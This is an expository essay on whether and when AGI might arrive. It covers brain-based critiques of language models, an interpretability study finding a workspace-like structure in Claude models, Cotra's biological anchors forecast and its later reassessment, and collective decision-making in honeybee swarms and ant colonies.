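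Open-ended research is still a weak point. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, an AGI would have to be able to decide whether a result is worth having.

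### Byrnes and the missing core

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. He expects future AGI to use a brain-like learning algorithm, which could run on a chip.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and Byrnes thinks it begins as a nearly uniform learning machine. The instructions for it have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. A correct and complete theory of what the layers do would let someone program a cortex that could do everything people do. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories, but no existing simulation comes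 close. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He guesses that it could train an AGI from scratch on roughly one gaming GPU.

Byrnes thinks language models rely on huge amounts of computation and human engineering. To get an AI to run a restaurant, a developer today might collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners to train it on, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in, whereas a person who takes over a restaurant learns on the job. He also thinks a model can learn only so much by imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar, but a language model trained on no grammatical language would not start producing any.

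Critics usually reply that companies have spent so much on AI that someone would already have found a far better method. Byrnes grants that such late discoveries are rare, but notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Another reply is that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that data and computation limit performance and the choice of algorithm matters little. But all of those alternatives learn by predicting text and might share a flaw, which weakens the argument. Other critics think the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a model of the world that predicts what comes next. In their view, the parts that language models lack correspond to older brain regions beneath the cortex, so AGI would be a language model with those parts added. Models are also no longer limited to imitation, because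 developers now train them by reward on mathematics and code as well, where a model can find solutions that no person wrote down.

The cortex shows that an efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists, but not that inefficient ones must fail. Byrnes believes language models will never reach general intelligence, though he says he might be wrong. Rising test scores can't settle the question, because he expects workarounds to keep producing gains for a while. His own standard, which is harder to meet with workarounds, is that an AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Most people couldn't do that either, and most employees have managers who give them tasks and keep projects on course. But groups of people do it without outside help, and Byrnes includes groups of AIs in his comparison.

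### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, whose brainlike architecture with a configurator was discussed earlier, also thinks language models are the wrong design. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He has long argued that text provides too little information. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about a byte a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By this count, the child learns from about as much data as the model, but the child's data is about objects that fall, roll and pass behind one another. LeCun wants machines to learn in the same way from video and similar sources.

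People born blind receive almost none of the bytes in this calculation, yet they still become generally intelligent. LeCun could answer that touch and movement teach the same physics, but they do so with far less data, so the volume of sensory input can't be what matters.

He has also argued that a system which writes one token at a time must drift into error. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, this is 37% for a thousand tokens and about 0.005% for ten thousand. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Models trained to reason at length often go back and correct mistakes. If they couldn't, tasks that take a skilled person many hours would be almost impossible for them. His argument about physical understanding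 is less affected by this evidence, since software tasks and small screen games provide little evidence about handling objects.

### More with less, or more with more

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) think adding up test results misses what intelligence is. They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A capability may appear quite suddenly with scale. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a language model with 6 billion parameters and 80% for one with 175 billion. Intelligence, in their sense, means solving many problems with a few compact ideas and small changes to them. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply to gravity, electric charge and sound. They call this doing "more with less", and think language models are closer to "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is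 Overrated*, sets out their argument and then attacks it.

Kilov answers that most human thinking would fail the same test. In Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who split his army into small groups and sent them down separate roads to a fortress. When the story came as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of the three had noticed the connection. In another experiment, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone found the solution.

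Human experts are also narrow. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players adapted worse than novices to arbitrary rule changes, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. Kilov concludes that expertise is mainly a large store of specialised responses, which looks flexible because the expert has met so many situations before. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count in a machine with millions of specialised modules, which he calls an archipelago of experts.

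This objection to the definition works, because nobody can deny intelligence to machines for a failing that most experts share. But the evidence on transfer does little to disprove the gap in learning between people and machines. Gick and Holyoak's readers could use the general's trick after reading about it once, as soon as someone told them it was relevant, and a novice bridge player picks up a changed rule from one explanation. Krakauer and colleagues similarly argue that people can take on a new task after a few minutes of verbal instruction, while other primates need long training. Language models also follow new instructions in a prompt without changing their weights, although they need an enormous amount of training before they can do so.

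An AGI doesn't have to learn from few examples, but being able to do so matters because some intellectual tasks have no large store of examples. A system that always needs many examples would depend on someone producing them first, so it might not be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Whether a language model is an assemblage of calculators depends on what happens inside it, which researchers can now partly observe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined whether the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic, contain anything like the global workspace, the shared blackboard that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain.

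Their method starts from the vector that a model keeps at each position in a text and revises layer by layer. They asked which words the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later on, if that vector changed slightly. In one particular text, the answer would mix a general readiness to produce a word with the demands of that text, so they averaged over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

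Here h_ℓ,t is the vector in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the top-layer vector at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and passing the product through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of a model's internal activity that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in that activity.

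The lens picks out words that a model is ready to produce, so changing them predictably changes what the model reports. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the new answer was the expected one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

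The researchers also tested whether different operations use the same representation. Swapping the representation of France for that of China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across sixteen kinds of question, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. This is some evidence against the picture of separate calculators, since one representation serves several purposes, but the swap failed too often to refute it.

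Routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model answered French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a wide band of layers. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and pick out answers from a text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

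The study also reports structural signatures. The J-space carries this kind of content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way up the model, between an early stage that processes the input and a late one that prepares the next token. Its capacity is limited to about 25 active word directions at once. Many of these are near-synonyms, and Dehaene and Naccache put the number of coherent ideas at around six. The directions also connect with the weights of more of the model's components than other directions do, as expected of a broadcast. When the researchers blended two country names into one input, the early layers followed the mixture in proportion, while the layers from about 38% upwards settled sharply on one country. A similar shift, which neuroscientists call ignition, happens in the brain when a faint image crosses into awareness.

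### What it has in common with a brain

Nobody built this arrangement into the models. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, suggest that it may be a general solution to flexible thinking that brains and machines both arrive at. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a plausible account of why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of outside responses that Anthropic published. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 before writing anything, a model has to store the 7 somewhere. If many later processes might need it, a shared format means that they don't each have to decode a separate format. Nanda also replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company, though he was not convinced of every detail about the structure.

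In Marr's terms, the brain and the model would then share part of what they compute, and perhaps the outline of a procedure, but on quite different hardware. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on particular cells with long fibres and on signals that keep circulating. A transformer has no special workspace units, and information passes up its layers once per token. The layers can imitate a fixed number of rounds of circulation, but for more rounds the model has to write down its intermediate results and read them back. Consistent with this, removing the J-space harmed the model's arithmetic much less when the model could write out its steps.

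But this convergence is less independent than that of octopus and mammal eyes, which evolved separately. A language model learns from text by people who, if the theory is right, were reporting the contents of their own workspaces. The structure is present before developers train the model to act as an assistant, so it may come from predicting that text. Looking for a workspace in a network trained on something other than human language, such as protein sequences, would test the idea better.

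Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing in the same set of responses, accept that some of the model's representations have a privileged role, but think Gurnee and colleagues need more evidence that these form a unified stream. The brain theory also requires specialised modules that work in parallel and all receive the broadcast, which the study doesn't demonstrate. Butlin and his co-authors add that this picture may be idealised even for the brain. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so it probably misses part of whatever workspace exists. The finding concerns access to information, so it leaves open whether the models experience anything.

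It also doesn't show that a workspace is enough for general intelligence. Haiku 4.5 uses its J-space in much the same way as larger Claude models do, and it is far from able to do everything people can. If a workspace is part of what makes people generally intelligent, then models that fall short of AGI already have a rough version of it. They must lack something else, and an obvious candidate is the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

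## The biological anchors forecast

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs without assuming that AGI will be built like a brain. James Watt similarly rated his steam engines by how many horses each could replace, though the engines did not work like horses. An estimate of the computation AGI needs is called a biological anchor when it is based on a biological quantity, such as how much computation a brain does. Some forecasters use this anchor to estimate when companies will be able to afford that much computation for training an AI, which could be a language model or anything else that learns on ordinary chips.

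Forecasters can't count a brain's arithmetic directly, because a brain doesn't handle numbers as a chip does, so they estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job. The unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The computation needed to train a system is measured in total FLOP, and the system's speed in FLOP per second.

### The brain in FLOP per second

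Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal, the whole brain comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Two of the four powers of ten in that range come from the estimate of FLOP per signal, which depends on how much of a synapse's chemistry matters for thinking.

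Carlsmith also made an estimate by scaling up from the computation a machine needs to do the job of the retina, a part of the nervous system whose function engineers understand fairly well. He derived an upper limit from physics too. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures assume the right software is available.

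The earlier estimate for emulating a human brain with simple neurons was 30 to 300 times higher than 10¹⁵. An emulator has to reproduce what the neurons do, whereas Carlsmith asked only how much arithmetic it would take to do the same tasks as the brain.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the brain's computation to forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model. She meant a single model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite AGI, since such a model might not do everything people can. She estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and how fast affordable computation would grow, then looked for the year when affordable computation would reach the required amount.

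Biology gives no single answer to the first question, so Cotra used six estimates. Two of them are totals of computation already done in nature. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about the first 32 years of a life, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. She also ruled out, or gave less probability to, amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those amounts were enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model by then. The resulting median was 10²⁸ FLOP.

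For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny worms called nematodes account for most of the total. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each doing 10⁴ FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the other four anchors, Cotra started from a model with roughly a brain's computing power and worked out how much training it would need:

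training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain. P is the number of weights, which she put at 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the number of weights, and α is about 0.8.

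H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but a decision about how to run a company may take years to judge. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges, each with its own anchor. The median for the long range corresponds to year-long examples, about one for each weight. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 3 × 10⁷ seconds and 3 × 10¹⁴ examples gives roughly 10³⁸.

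The genome anchor has a long horizon too, but only 7.5 × 10⁸ weights, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller set than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
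| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized number of weights | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
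| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

These are Cotra's own figures. Later accounts sometimes differ. For example, a 2022 summary by the research institute Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of compute it implies, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways of training on shorter tasks. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI systems need far more examples than people do.

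### From computation to a date

The effective computation companies can afford is the product of how much they spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it levelled off, and the amount of computation algorithms needed to halve every two to three years.

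Multiplied together, these long-run rates make effective computation grow about 2.5-fold a year. If it grows g-fold a year, closing a gap of n orders of magnitude (factors of ten) takes n / log₁₀(g) years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. A target of 10³⁵ FLOP was therefore twelve orders of magnitude away, or about 30 years at this rate.

Cotra's full calculation also included faster growth before 2025 and limits on later growth, but its result was close to this. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were still in flux. Two years later she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

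Other forecasters put different numbers into the same model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, used answers from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but thought the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost about $35 million, where she had assumed $1 billion. With their inputs, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell to about 20%. The anchors had not changed at all. (Cotra turned out to be much closer on spending.)

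### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is a poor guide to the amount an AI system needs. A brain also uses about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer.

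He also had a precedent in a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that 10¹³ calculations a second would match a brain and expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but AGI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also denied that algorithmic progress steadily reduces the computation a task needs. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* describes Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. At the slow rate Cotra assumed, ten years of progress would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 8 to 16, so the methods of 2006 should have been able to produce professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with more than a few layers, so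 the extra computation would have helped little.

Present language models support his main point. Llama 3.1 405B does about two FLOP per weight for each token, or about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second at the speed people read. By Cotra's figures, that is a few times what a mouse's brain does (about 10¹²) and a few hundred times less than what a human brain does. Yet the model can write computer programs, which a mouse can't, but can't find food in a field as a mouse does, so brain computation doesn't convert into machine ability at a single rate.

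Defenders of the framework can accept much of this. Epoch AI suggests treating the date as a soft upper limit, because training one enormous model is a crude way to get transformative AI and a cleverer method might get there sooner. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, stressed on his blog Cold Takes conclusions that don't need exact inputs. He wrote that AI models would probably reach the size of a human brain within a decade or so, and that even some of the extreme amounts of computation in Cotra's table would probably become affordable this century. But Cotra also put a probability on early dates, and a soft upper limit gives no reason to think transformative AI before 2030 is unlikely.

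The objection doesn't establish whether the forecast is too early or too late. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if AGI needs a discovery nobody has made, it could come long after the computation is cheap. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers searching hard for new methods would probably find one before the current ones succeeded in the 2050s. His argument is about how fast researchers make discoveries and doesn't depend on the brain.

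### Birds and planes

People who expect AGI to take a long time often point out that the brain is extremely complex, that nobody understands it and that it is far more efficient than any computer. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that these facts are almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build, because evolution produces complex, mysterious and efficient things even when a simple design would do the job.

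In 1900 a sceptic could have said the same about birds. Nobody fully understood how feathers, muscles and reflexes work together in flight, and nobody could build a machine like a bird, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. A good deal of a bird's complexity lets it grow from an egg, heal its injuries and live on seeds or insects, none of which an aeroplane has to do. Much of the brain's complexity could likewise come from having to grow by cell division and run on 20 watts, which an AGI in a data centre would not have to do.

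Kokotajlo suggested that the most important variable for flight was the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and that the equivalent for AI is computation. Once engines were good enough, inventors worked out the rest fairly quickly. He therefore thought the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5% weight, was a reasonable place to start.

The history of flight supports this less well than it supports his first point. Samuel Langley's Aerodrome had an engine of about 52 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew with about 12. The Wrights had spent years using gliders and a wind tunnel to learn how to shape a wing and control a machine. Power was necessary, but Langley had more than enough and still failed. The comparison is a good reply to the argument that AGI must be far off because brains are complicated, but it can't show how much computation is enough.

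### The reckoning in 2026

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked late to most people who follow AI closely. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of data from Epoch AI with the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

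Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Their largest error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200%, so each year's algorithms needed a third as much computation as the previous year's.

Altogether, Alexander says, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the difference is:

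12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

The second figure gives 2032 when counted from 2020. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The 3.6 may overstate the growth Cotra assumed. Her long-run inputs multiply to only about 2.5, and Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in computation before algorithmic improvements are included. A lower figure would make her error on growth larger.

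Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the computation needed to recognise images as accurately as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score and might not do so well on a transformative task. Her discount accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall. The rest came from the study's data, since later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while companies were working on the hardest tasks their models could almost do.

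Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objected to this division of effort well before the results were known. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for growth rates instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident.

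None of these errors came from the comparison with brains. A forecaster who took the target of 10³⁵ FLOP from another source and used the same growth rates would have predicted a date too late by the same number of years.

### How much the anchors matter

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, he says, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. That is true of the average, but the individual anchors lead to very different dates. Here is when effective computation would reach each median, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and growing at a constant rate:

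| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates span 23 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster one, so a mistake about the brain shifts the forecast less when growth is faster. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in the computation needed to run a model changes the computation needed to train it about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more examples. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, therefore becomes about eight orders of magnitude in training computation, which is still 14 years at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

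One critic replied to Alexander that the anchors were unsound from the start. A rough calculation with five inputs, each wrong by about a factor of two, is usually within a factor of five of the truth because some of the errors cancel. This works only if every input has some connection to what is being estimated. The critic saw no connection between nematode computation and how hard it is to design an AI, and thought Cotra's willingness to include that anchor should have made people doubt the rest. Averaging estimates helps when they are all noisy measurements of the same quantity, but the critic denied that the anchors were.

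This criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, and two errors that happen to cancel don't support the number between them. But the evolution anchor had a weight of only 10%, and the estimates for a brain-sized model don't depend on assumptions about worms. Their weakness, which Yudkowsky identified, is that the amount of computation a brain does might not indicate how large a model has to be.

The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has already appeared. Since 2024, developers have got better answers by letting models compute for longer before they reply. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count, but the critic thinks it explains much of the recent speed-up and is the sort of method Yudkowsky meant.

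In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on a problem that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found in the brain comparison. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Her model adds up algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, so it needs an estimate of how good algorithms were in that year. But the comparisons with kidneys and leaves contain no information about machine learning in 2020, and they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

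The correction doesn't show whether her figure was too high or too low. In the final calculation, she assumed that a brain-sized model needs only ten times as much computation to run as a brain. If that tenfold allowance was unnecessary, the training requirement falls about a hundredfold, and the forecast date moves earlier by nearly four years at the slower growth rate or two at the faster one.

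Alexander also thinks the short horizon is now ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and they are not AGI, but he confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon, which he cites, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's is the length of the examples it learns from. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next token, which has a horizon of about a second. If anything, their success on long tasks is evidence for the short horizon, although developers now also train them on longer tasks.

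The target itself remains almost untested, because nobody has built an AGI. Llama's training used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around 40 times the computation of a human lifetime, so matching a lifetime's computation was clearly not enough to produce AGI with the algorithms of 2024. At the measured growth rate, effective computation also passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor in 2025. It would reach the short-horizon median in 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2031, if companies can sustain that growth.

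## Ant and honeybee colonies that decide as a unit

In *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the Anteater is friends with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony who enjoys conversation. He talks to her by drawing trails in moist ground with a stick. The ants follow his trails and then start new ones, which he reads as her reply. He also eats some of the ants, and sees no conflict in this because his friendship is with the colony. He describes the ants as "dumb as can be", and none of them understands the conversation.

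Hofstadter compares ants in a colony to neurons in a brain. A person can converse although no neuron understands anything, so the ability must come from how the neurons are organised. He argues that a suitably organised colony could likewise converse although no ant can, and that anyone who looks for its intelligence inside a single ant is looking at the wrong level of description. Hofstadter gives little detail about how a colony could do this, as Bishop, Nasuto and colleagues (2013) complain in *Playing HeX with Aunt Hilary*.

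Studies of real colonies can test the comparison behind the conclusion, that interactions between insects play the same role as interactions between neurons. They can also show whether a colony ever does something that its members can't. They can't test the conclusion itself, because no real colony talks. Biologists have mostly studied these questions by watching homeless colonies choose a nest, a task in which some options are clearly better than others and the decision has a clear end.

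### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In spring, the old queen leaves a honeybee hive with thousands of workers. Most of them hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a new home, usually a hollow tree. A scout that finds a possible site inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle gives the distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow her directions, inspect the site and may come back to dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every return trip and eventually stops, so a site loses support unless it keeps attracting new scouts.

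Few bees in a swarm know what the possible nest sites are. Most never visit one, and most scouts visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. No bee has to compare the sites, because the swarm does so through the sites' competition for scouts.

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, used a computer model to study what makes a honeybee swarm's choice of nest site reliable. Scouts learn where to look from one another's dances, but each judges the site for herself before deciding how long to dance. The model swarm needed both behaviors to choose reliably. One scout's mistake could spread through the swarm if scouts copied the enthusiasm of the dancers they followed, and the swarm had trouble agreeing if they ignored the dances.

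Scouts also interfere with their rivals. A scout that favours one site may butt a bee that is dancing for another and give a short beep, known as a stop signal. After several of these, the dancer usually stops dancing. In an experiment reported in *Science* in 2012, Thomas Seeley and five colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals mostly from scouts marked at the other box. In *How Bees Choose Home*, Ghose compared stop signals to the inhibitory signals that groups of neurons use to suppress one another.

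The decision ends at the nest site, when enough scouts are there at the same time. They then return to the cluster and get the other bees ready to fly. This quorum can be as few as 15 scouts in a swarm of 4,000, according to Fordham University's account of Seeley's experiments. A higher quorum would make the choice slower but safer, since a poor site is less likely to attract many scouts by chance.

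### The same equations for neurons and insects

In a standard experiment on how brains decide, a monkey watches a screen of moving dots and has to look left or right, depending on which way most of them are moving. One population of neurons becomes more active as evidence for left builds up, and another does the same for right. The monkey moves its eyes when one of them reaches a threshold. Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a model of this kind of decision, which in simplified form is:

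dy₁/dt = I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂ + noise

dy₂/dt = I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁ + noise

Here y₁ and y₂ are the activities of the two populations, and I₁ and I₂ are the evidence that reaches them from the visual system. The constant k is how fast each population forgets, and w is how strongly each inhibits the other. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for D, the lead of population 1 over population 2:

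dD/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)D + noise

If w is smaller than k, old evidence gradually loses its influence. If w is larger, an early lead reinforces itself, even if it came from noise. If the two are equal, the middle term is zero and D drifts at a steady rate towards the better-supported answer, with random fluctuations. This is the drift-diffusion model, which is statistically optimal because no other procedure decides faster on average at the same error rate.

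The threshold sets the balance between speed and accuracy. If the drift is A, the noise is c and the thresholds are at +z and −z, then:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

average decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)

A swarm's quorum works like the threshold z. When Az/c² is 1, the error rate is about 12%. Doubling z reduces the error rate to 1.8% but makes the decision take about two and a half times as long.

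Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, asked whether colonies could also be optimal. Adams and Atterbury (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information*, set out the equation for a rock ant colony choosing between two nests, which without its noise terms is:

dy₁/dt = q₁s + r′₁y₁ + r₂y₂ − r₁y₁ − k₁y₁

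Now y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of ants recruiting to each nest, and s is the number of scouts that support neither. The first term represents scouts finding nest 1 by themselves. The second represents recruitment, which in these ants means that one ant leads another to the nest. It drops to zero when no uncommitted scouts are left. The next two terms represent ants switching from nest 2 to nest 1 and from nest 1 to nest 2, and the last represents ants giving up. The equation for nest 2 is the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped.

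This model is optimal only if the rates at which ants switch and give up depend on the quality of both nests. An ant would then have to know about a nest she may never have visited, which is unrealistic. Honeybee recruitment differs because a dancer has to meet an uncommitted bee, so the second term becomes r′₁y₁s. That alone doesn't make the swarm optimal either, but a version in which dancers can switch directly from one site to the other becomes optimal once no uncommitted scouts remain.

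A simplified case shows how competition for supporters can do the same work as weighing evidence. Suppose that all n scouts have taken a side and that a scout switches only after meeting one from the other side. If a is the rate at which supporters of site 1 convert their rivals, and b is the rate for site 2, then:

dy₁/dt = (a − b)y₁y₂

d/dt ln(y₁/y₂) = (a − b)n

The logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' sizes therefore drifts at a constant rate, and noise in a and b makes it fluctuate. This is the drift-diffusion model again, although no bee has compared the two sites.

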